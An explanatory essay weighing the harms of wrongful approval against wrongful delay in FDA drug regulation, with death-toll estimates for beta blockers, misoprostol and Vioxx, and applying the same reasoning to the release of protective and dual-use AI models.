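# Weighing the harms of delaying protective AI applications under safety regulation

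## The two mistakes a safety regulator can make

Governments require the makers of some products, especially medicines, to get permission before selling them. A regulator can err by approving a product that harms people or by holding back one that would have protected them. Regulating artificial intelligence carries the same two risks. Some AI systems help to detect disease, find faults in software or design medicines, and some of these could also help an attacker, so somebody has to decide when to release them and to whom. Drug regulators have faced this kind of choice for more than sixty years, and much of the evidence about the harm from either mistake comes from their work.

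| | The product does more good than harm | The product does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Correct release | Wrongful approval |
| Held back | Wrongful delay | Correct refusal |

*Wrongful approval* means letting through a product that does more harm than good. *Wrongful delay* means rejecting or holding back a product that does more good than harm. "Wrongful" describes the outcome and doesn't imply negligence, since a careful official with honest evidence can make either mistake. Wrongful delay can range from a few weeks to a permanent refusal. The *cost of delay* is the additional harm the product would have prevented had it been available earlier, compared with what people would have used instead. A year's wait for the first treatment of a fatal disease therefore does far more harm than a year's wait for a slightly better version of a drug patients already have.

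Many writers call the two mistakes "type I" and "type II" errors, but they do not agree on which is which. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay critical of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), type 1 means allowing a harmful drug. In Townhall's *FDA Policies Kill*, a similarly critical opinion column, type I means rejecting or delaying a safe and effective one. The terms come from statistics, where a type I error is the rejection of a starting assumption that is true. Approving a bad drug is therefore a type I error if the starting assumption is that the drug is bad, and refusing a good drug is a type I error if the assumption is that the drug is good. Usage can be inconsistent even within one article. The subtitle of Cohrssen and Miller (2016), *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, refers to the agency's "fear of Type II errors", but they define type II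 as blocking a beneficial product and accuse the agency of preferring that mistake.

### Approval before sale, and the law of 1962

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first tests it in animals, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. These trials usually run in three phases: a small one to find a tolerable dose, a larger one to look for an effect in patients, and a still larger one to measure benefits and side effects, commonly against a comparison group. The company then files a new drug application and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

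The earlier law, from 1938, required only evidence of safety. It also let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, according to the agency's 2012 anniversary article, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, ended that arrangement. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* notes that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug when the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a recently hired FDA medical officer. Kelsey refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was more anecdotal than clinical. In other countries, women who had taken thalidomide gave birth to thousands of children with shortened or missing limbs. The manufacturer had also sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and the FDA ties 17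 births of deformed infants in the United States to the drug. While the application was pending, though, nobody could have said for certain whether Kelsey was preventing a disaster or wrongly delaying a drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and advertising since 1959. After thalidomide he reintroduced his bill with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, both houses of Congress passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required manufacturers to prove, with adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe. They gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application and required its approval before any sale. The approval requirement matters a good deal for delay because FDA inaction, which had previously let a drug onto the market, now kept it off.

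Cohrssen and Miller rightly object that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, because the problem with thalidomide was safety. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, defended the requirement by citing diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). Doctors widely prescribed the drug in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage, although no well-controlled study had shown that it did. In 1971 Arthur Herbst showed that the daughters of women who took it had a markedly higher rate of vaginal cancer. Schmidt conceded that nobody could have been expected to foresee a harm that appears 15 to 20 years later in the patient's child. But a controlled trial could easily have shown that the drug did not work, which would have left no reason to take any risk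 with it.

The FDA reviewed the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about one-third of them ineffective. This is a good reason to test whether drugs work, but it doesn't settle how long testing should delay the effective ones.

### Why one mistake is seen and the other is not

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* illustrates the difference with an imaginary boy in Michigan. If a new drug's side effects kill him, reporters film his hospital bed and interview his parents, and people blame the company and the officials who approved the drug. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug exists. Grabowski argued in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) that the agency faces heavy penalties for approving a drug with serious unforeseen effects, while the harms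 of delay are less visible and fall entirely on other people.

Deaths caused by a delay get less publicity, and they also cannot be identified individually. A patient who dies of a second heart attack while a preventive drug awaits approval might have died even with the drug. The effect of the delay appears only as a difference between two death rates, one of which has to be estimated.

The essay also argues that wrongful approval tends to correct itself, because injuries lead to complaints, lawsuits and medical review, while wrongful delay prompts no similar response. That holds for harms that appear quickly, but diethylstilbestrol was in wide use for two decades before anyone connected it with cancer. Delay can also provoke public opposition when the people affected are organised and know which drugs they are waiting for. In the 1980s, AIDS activists, many of them patients with no other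 treatment, protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs.

Critics of the agency often support the argument about incentives with a remark that Schmidt made in 1974. As Townhall quotes him, he had searched the agency's whole history and found no case in which Congress held an inquiry because a new drug had not been approved. Because Schmidt headed the agency, his remark is good evidence of what its leaders expected from Congress. He was more direct in his prepared testimony that August, when he told the senators that, faced with difficult decisions, "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". A regulator may be right to do that if the typical wrongful approval does more damage than the typical wrongful delay, but Schmidt gave no figures in his testimony to show whether it does.

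The same hearings also contain evidence of pressure in the opposite direction. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired them, opened with two conflicting complaints about the agency. One was that its slowness deprived Americans of treatments available earlier abroad (the *drug lag*), and the other was that there was no such lag and the real danger was laxity. Eleven present and former FDA employees then testified. According to Kennedy's summary, they said that to their knowledge nobody had ever overturned a reviewer's decision to approve a drug, and that superiors questioned their judgement only when they disapproved one. Schmidt and his director of drugs, Richard Crout, replied that approvals and refusals went through the same steps, and Crout called it stupid to suppose that managers wanted another thalidomide on their consciences. Both accounts may be partly true, with Congress and the press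 pushing towards caution and the drug companies towards approval.

Congress also stopped ignoring delay. Its audit office, the GAO, compared American drug approval with that of several other countries to learn why theirs was faster. In 1979 the pharmacologist William Wardell cited the GAO's finding that an application took 34 months on average, although the statutory limit was six.

The best-known story from inside the agency comes from Henry Miller, who co-wrote *The FDA's Dr. Nos* and led the FDA team that reviewed human insulin made in genetically engineered bacteria, the first medicine of its kind. In his account from 2000, the team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign in case something went wrong: "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller told the story again about two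 decades later for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. In that version the supervisor's words are different, though the sense is the same, and the ending is fuller. A month after the refusal, the supervisor went on holiday, Miller took the file to the division director, and the director signed. Approval had taken five months, compared with an average of 30.5.

In Miller's story, an official worries about blame, but the approval was also one of the fastest of its time. Coda Story, a news site, reports that the officer who was reluctant to move so fast had also asked for an investigation after seven participants left the trials, and that none took place. If so, concerns about the data may have contributed to his caution. The accounts also differ on the size of the trials, which Miller puts at thousands of diabetics and Coda Story at fewer than 400 people. Diabetics already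 had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a few more months of review would probably have led to few deaths. Miller's anecdote is therefore useful evidence of a motive, but poor evidence of how much harm that motive did.

Some FDA insiders have also criticized the agency's approvals. In 1998 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, surveyed 172 FDA medical officers and received 53 replies. Nineteen officers named a total of 27 drugs that they had reviewed in the previous three years and thought the agency should not have approved. Five named six drugs that they thought it had wrongly rejected. Fewer than a third of the officers replied, and those unhappy about approvals may have been the most likely to do so. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the view that the agency errs only by delaying drugs.

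### The same decision for AI

One protective use of AI is a program that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) and draws a radiologist's attention to a tumour they might otherwise miss. A model that examines program code can find flaws that criminals could use to break into a hospital's computers, so that the software's maintainers can fix them first. A model that designs antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to bind to a virus or toxin, can give a laboratory new candidate treatments. If any of these arrives late, the people it would have protected are as hard to identify as the victims of a delayed drug.

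The mammogram reader is much like a drug. If it is bad, it harms the patients it was meant to help, and a trial can measure that harm. The other two are *dual-use*, meaning usable both to protect and to attack. A list of software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer, and custom-made proteins might be useful to somebody who wants to do harm. A dual-use model can therefore belong in both columns of the table. It does good when it reaches *defenders*, the people and organisations that use AI to prevent or repair harm, and damage when it reaches attackers. Testing the model in isolation cannot settle which effect is larger, because that depends on who has the model and how fast the defenders act on what they find.

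AI developers can divide the release decision up in some ways. *Staged access* means releasing a model to some users before others, such as to the maintainers of widely used software before the general public. A *safety filter*, which developers call a classifier, automatically blocks or reroutes requests that it rates as dangerous. Each request therefore involves a small release decision, and the filter can make both mistakes many times a day. A developer loses these controls by publishing an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. After 1962 the FDA removed more than 700 drug products from the market for lack of effectiveness, but nobody can withdraw a model that is already on thousands of private machines.

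Developers decide whether and when to release most AI models. Software that reads mammograms generally has to satisfy a medical-device regulator, but a general-purpose model that can find software flaws usually comes out when its developer considers it ready, based on the developer's own tests and policies. Governments have begun to step in, with a US executive order in June 2026 and the suspension that month of two models made by the American developer Anthropic. Developers' incentives also differ from those Grabowski described. An FDA reviewer earns nothing from an approval, while a developer that waits gives up revenue and may lose ground to competitors. Because developers also fear blame for a visible disaster, it is hard to predict whether a given company will tend to release too early or too late, and the drug critics' account of timid officials cannot be applied to developers unchanged.

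Decision-makers in companies and governments should start by estimating the harm from both mistakes, including the deaths and break-ins that nobody will ever trace to a delay. They can then use those estimates to decide how much evidence of safety to demand and how long it is worth waiting for more. If the system is dual-use, they should next decide who gets access and when. The last step is to write the rule, including its deadlines and what happens by default if the reviewer does not act.

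## How to count the lives lost to slow drug approval

An analyst can estimate in five steps how many patients an earlier approval would have saved:

1. Find the date on which patients could have had the drug.
2. Estimate how far the drug lowers a user's risk of dying.
3. Estimate how many patients would have taken it each year.
4. Subtract the protection those patients got from what they used instead.
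5. Multiply by the length of the delay.

The number of lives lost to a delay is *T* × *N* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁), where *T* is the delay in years, *N* is the number of patients a year who would have taken the drug, *r*₀ is their risk of dying with the treatment they actually had, and *r*₁ is their risk with the new drug.

*Deadly Overcaution*, a critique of the FDA by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, counts the lives lost while streptokinase awaited approval. The drug dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. In the 1980s about 700,000 Americans a year were hospitalized with a heart attack, and 9 percent of them died there. Streptokinase cut those deaths by 18 percent, lowering the risk from 9 percent to about 7.4 percent, so giving it to every patient would have saved about 11,000 people a year. The FDA took two years to approve the drug for intravenous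 use, which puts the number of lives lost at about 22,000.

This count is better than most because the 18 percent refers to deaths rather than a laboratory measurement. It is still too high, because it assumes that the drug would have reached every patient, which no drug does, and that the FDA could have approved it on the day the application arrived. If a careful review needs six months, the avoidable delay was eighteen months instead of two years, and the total falls by a quarter.

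Low eventual use of a drug reduces the number of lives lost to a delay in approving it, but slow uptake only spreads the loss over later years. The common objection to such counts, that doctors take up new drugs slowly and so little would have happened in the extra months anyway, is therefore only partly right. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if every patient took it, and that 10 percent of patients take it in the first year, 20 percent in the second, and so on up to 50 percent, where use levels off. A one-year delay pushes this schedule back by a year, so 100 fewer lives are saved in each of the first five years. The total loss is 500 lives, which is the number the drug saves in one year at its eventual level of use.

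The argument fails when something other than approval determines how quickly a drug comes into use. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, notes that drugs for high blood pressure were little used for more than a decade after the first approvals, until public education campaigns encouraged people to seek treatment. Approving those drugs a year earlier might have saved relatively few people. Gieringer adds that the FDA may itself have slowed their use, because for many years it approved them only for severe cases.

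The treatments patients use while waiting for an approved one may increase the loss rather than reduce it. Mulligan (2021) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that patients may turn to untested and possibly dangerous treatments outside the FDA's control, in which case *r*₀ may be higher than the risk of taking nothing.

### Comparing America with Britain

One way to find out when a drug could have arrived is to look at when it arrived in another country. William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, which had similar standards of medicine. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) reports his results for 180 drugs, in nine areas of treatment, that came onto the market in one or both countries between 1962 and 1971.

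| | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in both countries by the end of 1971 | 43 drugs, by 2.8 years on average | 25 drugs, by 2.4 years on average |
| On sale in only one country | 77 drugs, for 3.3 years on average | 21 drugs, for 3.2 years on average |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. The net American lag averaged only about nine months across all 82 shared drugs. The larger difference was in the drugs Americans could not get at all, although some of those may have added little to what American doctors already had.

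Wardell and Lasagna also made an early attempt to estimate how many deaths an approval delay had caused. For five years, Britain had an approved benzodiazepine sleeping pill and the United States did not. Benzodiazepines are much safer in overdose than the barbiturates they replaced. Official figures, which the book calls a gross underestimate, implied at least 3,700 accidental fatal poisonings from sedatives and sleeping pills in the United States over that period. In New Zealand, where the poisons centre recommended the switch, one of the new drugs accounted for a third of all sleeping-pill use by 1971. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that earlier introduction would have prevented about a third of the American deaths, or roughly 1,200.

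That estimate is more careful than many later ones because it uses uptake figures from a real country and counts only deaths from the drugs the new one would have replaced. It assumes official endorsement and vigorous promotion as well as approval. American doctors could also have prescribed Valium, a benzodiazepine already on sale, as a sleeping pill, though the FDA had not approved it for that use and official policy discouraged such prescribing.

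The gap narrowed after 1971 in some fields. By 1974 Britain had lost its lead in antibiotics and most of the gap in asthma drugs had closed, but the gap in blood-pressure drugs remained. In *The Drug Lag* (1989), Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues found a lag of 1.9 years in both halves of the decade to 1987. The British lead was 3.2 years for heart and circulation drugs but under a year for drugs against infection.

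### Why an average delay gives the wrong total

Gieringer tried to estimate the deaths from delay across all drugs. With help from physicians, he judged how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. His range implies that a decade's worth of new drugs lowered annual deaths by 37,000 to 76,000, or by 32,000 to 65,000 excluding tuberculosis drugs. Delaying them all by a year would therefore have caused a one-time loss of that many lives. Using approval times of 8 to 19 months, he estimated that delay led to the loss of 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade.

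Gieringer's work is strongest on high blood pressure and stroke, where surveys of drug use gave him an answer close to the experts'. Elsewhere he relied on what he called best guesses. A bigger problem is that he multiplied the benefits of one period's drugs by the delays of another period. He acknowledged that most of the fall in deaths came from drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA's delays were fairly short.

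His method also assumes that important drugs wait as long as minor ones. Dranove and Meltzer (1994), in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, tested this by comparing a drug's importance with the time from its first patent application anywhere in the world to its FDA approval. The average time had risen from 3.5 to 13.5 years since 1962. This includes the company's research and testing as well as the FDA's review. But more important drugs reached approval faster, and Dranove and Meltzer concluded that earlier writers had probably overstated the harm from the delay.

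Multiplying the average delay by the drugs' combined yearly benefit can greatly misstate the number of lives lost. Suppose that one drug saves 1,000 lives a year and is delayed by one year, while another saves 10 lives a year and is delayed by three. The true loss is 1,030 lives, but multiplying the average delay of two years by the combined benefit of 1,010 lives a year gives 2,020, almost twice as many.

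The tendency has exceptions. Valproate was already a drug of choice abroad for some kinds of epilepsy when its American sponsor applied to begin human trials in 1974. The FDA nevertheless gave it a lower priority, according to a passage from Wardell that the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes, and did not approve it until 1978. Anyone counting the lives lost to delay should therefore work drug by drug where possible, starting with the few drugs that save many lives.

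### Beta blockers: 1,500 deaths or 100,000

The most widely repeated death count in the debate about the FDA concerns beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Some of them also prevent second heart attacks. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that "as many as 100,000 people" died while waiting for approval. Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, estimates that about 30,000 did.

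Britain approved propranolol, an early beta blocker, in 1965, and the FDA followed in 1968, though only for a few uses. Over the next decade the agency held back newer beta blockers while it waited for long animal studies on whether they caused tumours. Clinical evidence that beta blockers could prevent second heart attacks began to appear in 1974. A trial published in the spring of 1981 showed that timolol, available in Britain since 1974, cut deaths among heart attack survivors. The FDA approved it for that purpose seven months later. According to Gieringer, the agency estimated that it would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year.

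At that rate, 100,000 deaths would require at least ten years of delay, so the delay would have to have started in 1971 or earlier, before the evidence existed. The Daily Signal reaches the same total in about six years by using a higher figure of up to 17,000 lives a year. The 100,000 figure appeared before the approval, in a *Wall Street Journal* editorial headed "100,000 Killed" at the beginning of November 1981.

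Pandolfi attributes the 30,000 deaths to a three-year delay between British and American approval but does not show the calculation. The figure equals three years at 10,000 lives a year, Wardell's estimate of how many lives practolol, another beta blocker, would save if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. If Pandolfi used that estimate, the calculation wrongly applies it to propranolol's three-year delay, which ended in 1968, six years before anyone had clinical evidence of the benefit behind Wardell's estimate.

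Gieringer's own calculation is easier to defend. He gives 4,000 to 5,800 deaths for the seven months after the timolol trial, and 45,000 to 70,000 if the delay began in 1974. For both ranges he uses the FDA's yearly estimate unadjusted, though it is probably based on every suitable patient taking the drug. He also makes no allowance for patients whose doctors were already prescribing propranolol for this purpose without FDA approval. The table adjusts the count for both factors, using illustrative figures.

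| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per year at full use | 6,500 | 10,000 |
| Length of delay | 7 months, from the timolol trial | 7 years, from the 1974 evidence |
| Suitable patients who would take the drug | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Share of them already taking propranolol | 20 percent | None |
| Lives lost | About 1,500 | 70,000 |

The 50 percent is close to the share of Americans with high blood pressure who had it under control after the education campaigns of the 1970s. The 20 percent is a guess and may be high, because doctors were reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

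Most of the difference between the totals comes from the starting date. The cautious usage figures, applied to the full seven years, give 18,000 to 28,000 deaths. A count in the low thousands covers only the time the FDA took to act on a clear trial, while one in the tens of thousands covers its whole policy towards beta blockers from 1974. Someone who quotes the higher range is claiming that the FDA should have acted on the 1974 evidence, before it was settled whether the drugs caused tumours. Wardell thought it should have, but Donald Kennedy, the FDA commissioner at the time, replied that some beta blockers did turn out to be potential causes of tumours and that the agency had spared Americans a dangerous exposure.

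### Misoprostol: a total that became a yearly rate

Misoprostol prevents stomach ulcers in people who take aspirin and similar painkillers, often for arthritis. The usual claim is that the FDA's delay in approving it caused 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, a blog post summarising an argument by Henry Miller, gives that range as the toll for each year of a delay that lasted more than three years. That would mean at least 24,000 to 45,000 deaths.

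The figure is a total for the nine and a half months that the FDA spent on the application. *Deadly Overcaution* took the FDA's estimate that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year and multiplied it by an effectiveness of 94 percent and by the length of the review, which gives about 7,400 to 14,900. The delay of more than three years in the retelling appears to be a different interval, from the drug's first approvals abroad in 1985 to its American approval in December 1988. The FDA had no application to approve for most of that time, although its testing requirements may have contributed to the wait.

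Even as a total, 8,000 to 15,000 is too high to use as an estimate. The institute took the 94 percent figure from the manufacturer's press release, where it describes a fall in ulcers, and assumed that deaths would fall by the same proportion. It also assumed that everyone at risk would take the drug. The institute admits that misoprostol might never reach all of them and correctly answers that whatever level of use it did reach would have come nine and a half months sooner. But it did not reduce the number of deaths to match the expected level of use. If a fifth of the people at risk eventually took misoprostol, the same calculation would give about 1,500 to 3,000 deaths, and fewer still if the drug prevented ulcers better than it prevented fatal bleeding.

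### Drugs that companies never developed

Counting the deaths from a delayed drug leaves out the drugs that companies abandoned, or never began, because approval had become too slow or expensive. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss. Companies had introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active molecule nobody had sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

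Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, explain how Peltzman used this fall to estimate the law's effect. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he worked out how the number of new drugs responded to demand, including the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used that relationship to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the entire gap between the forecast and actual numbers to the law. Gieringer reports that Peltzman estimated the cost to consumers at $350 million to $450 million, against benefits of $100 million. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute likens the net loss to a 5 to 10 percent tax on every prescription.

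The weak point is the attribution. The number of new drugs had begun to fall some months before the law took effect, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes that Peltzman's forecast could not detect:

- Chemists had perhaps already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s.
- Better methods of safety testing were making development more expensive, whatever the law required.
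- Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that companies would have tested fewer venturesome drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

Wardell dismissed the idea that researchers were running out of discoveries, because the science of drugs was advancing quickly. Gieringer also cites a later study by Steven Wiggins, which used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation had cut the rate of new drugs by 60 percent. The law probably caused a substantial part of the fall, but Peltzman's figure is better treated as an upper limit.

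Some defenders of the law argued that the missing drugs were mostly useless, so the FDA had only saved patients from wasting money. Peltzman checked this against the judgements of hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association's expert council, and found that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's finding that about a third of the drugs it had approved before 1962 did not work. The difference may be partly because the FDA included combinations and new forms of older drugs, which Peltzman left out.

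Sales figures give some support to Peltzman. Grabowski and colleagues found that companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in 1957–61 and 76 in 1967–71, a fall of about two-thirds. The share of prescription-drug sales that came from each period's new drugs fell slightly more steeply, from 20 percent to 5.5 percent. If nobody had wanted the missing drugs, that share should have fallen less. Sales are an imperfect guide to health benefits, however, because a poor drug can sell well through advertising and a life-saving drug for a rare disease may sell very little.

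More recent evidence suggests that companies still respond to the length of review. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, reports that a doubling of review time is associated with about six fewer drugs in development for the disease concerned. The longer reviews may not be the cause, since diseases that scientists understand poorly could have both slow reviews and few promising drugs.

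### Why long trials favour late-stage cancer

The length of clinical trials can also change which diseases companies work on. A patent lasts 20 years, and the trials use up part of that time. A company can learn within a few years whether a drug prolongs the lives of people with advanced cancer, but a trial of a drug to prevent cancer may take decades to show a difference in deaths, leaving little of the patent term.

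The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams observed in a 2015 paper, quoted on the economics website Econlib, that all eight lung cancer drugs approved in the previous five years were for the most advanced form of the disease. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer, and had approved only six to prevent any cancer.

The economists used blood cancers as a comparison because researchers studying them have had surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for survival, so a trial can finish before most of its patients have died. They found that surrogate endpoints brought in more research and that patients benefited. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with other cancers in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits. Valuing each year at $100,000 puts the loss at $89 billion for that group of patients alone, with a 95 percent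 confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

The loss is probably real, but the interval is so wide that nobody should quote the $89 billion without it. Slow approval doesn't cause all of the loss. The trials take years because cancer patients live for years, and the loss also depends on how long patents last. Early-stage trials usually need more patients, so companies might neglect them even with longer patents.

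The estimate also depends on finding surrogate endpoints that predict survival. Readers of the Econlib post pointed to troglitazone and rosiglitazone, diabetes drugs that the FDA approved because they lowered blood sugar but that, in the readers' view, did more harm than good. Accepting a surrogate endpoint before anyone has validated it would save time but risk such mistakes. Budish, Roin and Williams recommend public funding for validation, because a company that paid for it would help its competitors as much as itself. They cite the Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that followed its subjects for decades and established that high blood pressure and cholesterol lead to heart disease. The FDA later accepted both as surrogate endpoints, and almost all the main heart drugs reached the market that way.

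### The drug lag now runs the other way

By the late 1990s the United States had gone from lagging behind other countries in launching new drugs to leading them. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2003), in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, followed 85 new drugs that companies launched in Britain or the United States between 1994 and 1998. Companies had launched 73 of them in the United States, more than in any of the other 24 large markets in the study, with Germany second. Selecting drugs this way favours Britain and the United States over other countries, but not the United States over Britain.

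American reviews had also become shorter after Congress introduced fees that paid for more reviewers. The Mercatus Center gives an average of 466 days, or about 15 months, for drugs approved after 1999, compared with the 34 months that the GAO found in 1979. Individual reviews in the Mercatus figures took from 46 to 1,827 days.

These figures show which way the lag turned, but not its current size in months or whether regulators elsewhere are now slower. Danzon and colleagues argue that a manufacturer may launch late, or not at all, in a country that insists on a low price, because other countries may then demand the same price. A faster safety review would do little for patients there.

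The drug lag is also a poor measure of the total harm from delay. If every country took 15 months to review a life-saving drug, the lag between them would be zero, but patients everywhere would still wait 15 months.

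## How to count the harm done by faster drug approval

From the late 1980s the United States sped up drug approval by shortening FDA reviews and by letting companies sell some drugs on less evidence. If the old caution had been protecting patients, these changes should have led to more wrongful approvals, and researchers have been looking for them ever since.

The formula for lives lost to a delay also works for a wrongful approval if the two risks are swapped: *T* × *N* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀). *T* is now the time the drug spends on the market before it is withdrawn. This count can draw on the medical records of real patients who took the drug. But *r*₁, the risk with the drug, is hard to estimate because the harm may look exactly like the illnesses those patients would have had anyway.

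### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA a fee with each application ($573,500 by 2004), which the agency spends on reviewing new drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a real advance on existing treatment. For other drugs it was twelve months at first and later ten. The FDA can meet the deadline by approving the application, rejecting it, or replying that it has problems to fix. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, cite an estimate that review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002, and that the law accounted for about two-thirds of the fall.

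Nobody could have predicted the effect on safety, because extra staff can find more problems in the same number of months but may find fewer if they are racing a deadline. The National Academies calculated that fees made up 42.5 percent of the FDA drug centre's budget in 2006, and found that the growth in staff had gone largely into shortening reviews.

### Life-years gained and lost

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) weighed the law's benefits against its harms in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They called the second figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed all of those withdrawals to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

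Philipson and colleagues estimated the life-years gained from sales data. They valued earlier access at $14 billion to $31 billion, then converted that total at what works out as $100,000 per life-year. Drug companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of it. The patients' share alone, $7 billion to $20 billion, converts to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than 56,000. But sales are a rough guide to health. Vioxx, for example, sold very well in those years even though it raised the risk of heart attacks.

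### Vioxx: 1,300 deaths or 60,000

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, using the reports that doctors, patients and companies send the FDA when they suspect a drug of causing harm. The FDA itself warns against using these reports to calculate how often a reaction occurs, because so many reactions go unreported. Heart attacks caused by Vioxx were especially likely to go unreported, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

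In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, to compare rates of heart disease in patients on Vioxx and patients on other painkillers. They combined estimates of the extra risk with the number of American prescriptions and arrived at 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. Nationally, about 44 percent of such cases were fatal, which implies 39,000 to 62,000 deaths.

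This estimate is uncertain too. At the 27 percent fatality rate in the Kaiser records, it falls to between 24,000 and 38,000 deaths. The extra risk also depends on the dose and on which painkiller is used for comparison. Vioxx caused fewer stomach bleeds than older painkillers, so a full count would subtract the deaths it prevented. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, dismissed the estimate by saying "These are not real deaths", meaning that they came from a model. Nobody can name these victims or the people who died waiting for beta blockers, but both groups were real. The wrongful approval of Vioxx probably killed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely out of sight for five years, so the usual contrast between visible harm from approval and invisible harm from delay does not hold here.

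Philipson and colleagues assumed that each person killed by Vioxx lost 16.2 years of life. If Graham's estimate of the deaths replaces theirs, the total loss is 630,000 to 1 million life-years, far above their "extreme upper bound" for all the withdrawn drugs together. Faster reviews may be responsible for only part of this loss. Two-thirds of the ten-month fall in review times is about seven months, so the law may only have put Vioxx on sale seven months early. If the harm built up evenly over the 64 months of sales, those seven months account for about a ninth of it.

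| | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gained from earlier access to all drugs | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| The same, leaving out company profits | 70,000 to 200,000 |
| Lost to all withdrawn drugs, using reports to the FDA | At most 56,000 |
| Lost to Vioxx, if a slower review would have stopped it | 630,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Lost to Vioxx, if a slower review would only have postponed it | 70,000 to 110,000 |

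There is some case for counting the larger loss. The FDA took about six months to review Vioxx. In 2000, the year after approval, a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. In the late 1980s reviews usually took about two and a half years, and a review that long would still have been open when the trial reported. However, Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and in 2002 the FDA changed the label and left the drug on sale. Since the FDA kept Vioxx on the market after seeing the trial, it might well have approved the drug even if it had seen the trial first. The smaller loss is therefore easier to defend as the harm from faster review, and using it puts the law's net effect somewhere between a clear gain and a slight loss.

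### Do faster reviews lead to more reported harm?

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, compared 310 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001 with each other, rather than totalling gains and losses. She counted the serious reactions reported in each drug's first two years, adjusting for how widely doctors used the drug, how novel it was and who took it. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. The 310 drugs had 17,797 reported deaths, or about 57 each, so 11 percent means roughly six more per drug. The true number could be higher, because reactions are underreported, or lower, because a report shows only that someone suspected the drug and many of these patients were already gravely ill.

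Grabowski and Wang looked at the same kind of reports for drugs launched between 1992 and 2002 and found no link between the reports and review time after controlling for other differences. One reason may be that Olson included drugs from 1990 to 1992, when the average review took 31 months, while their sample had few reviews that long.

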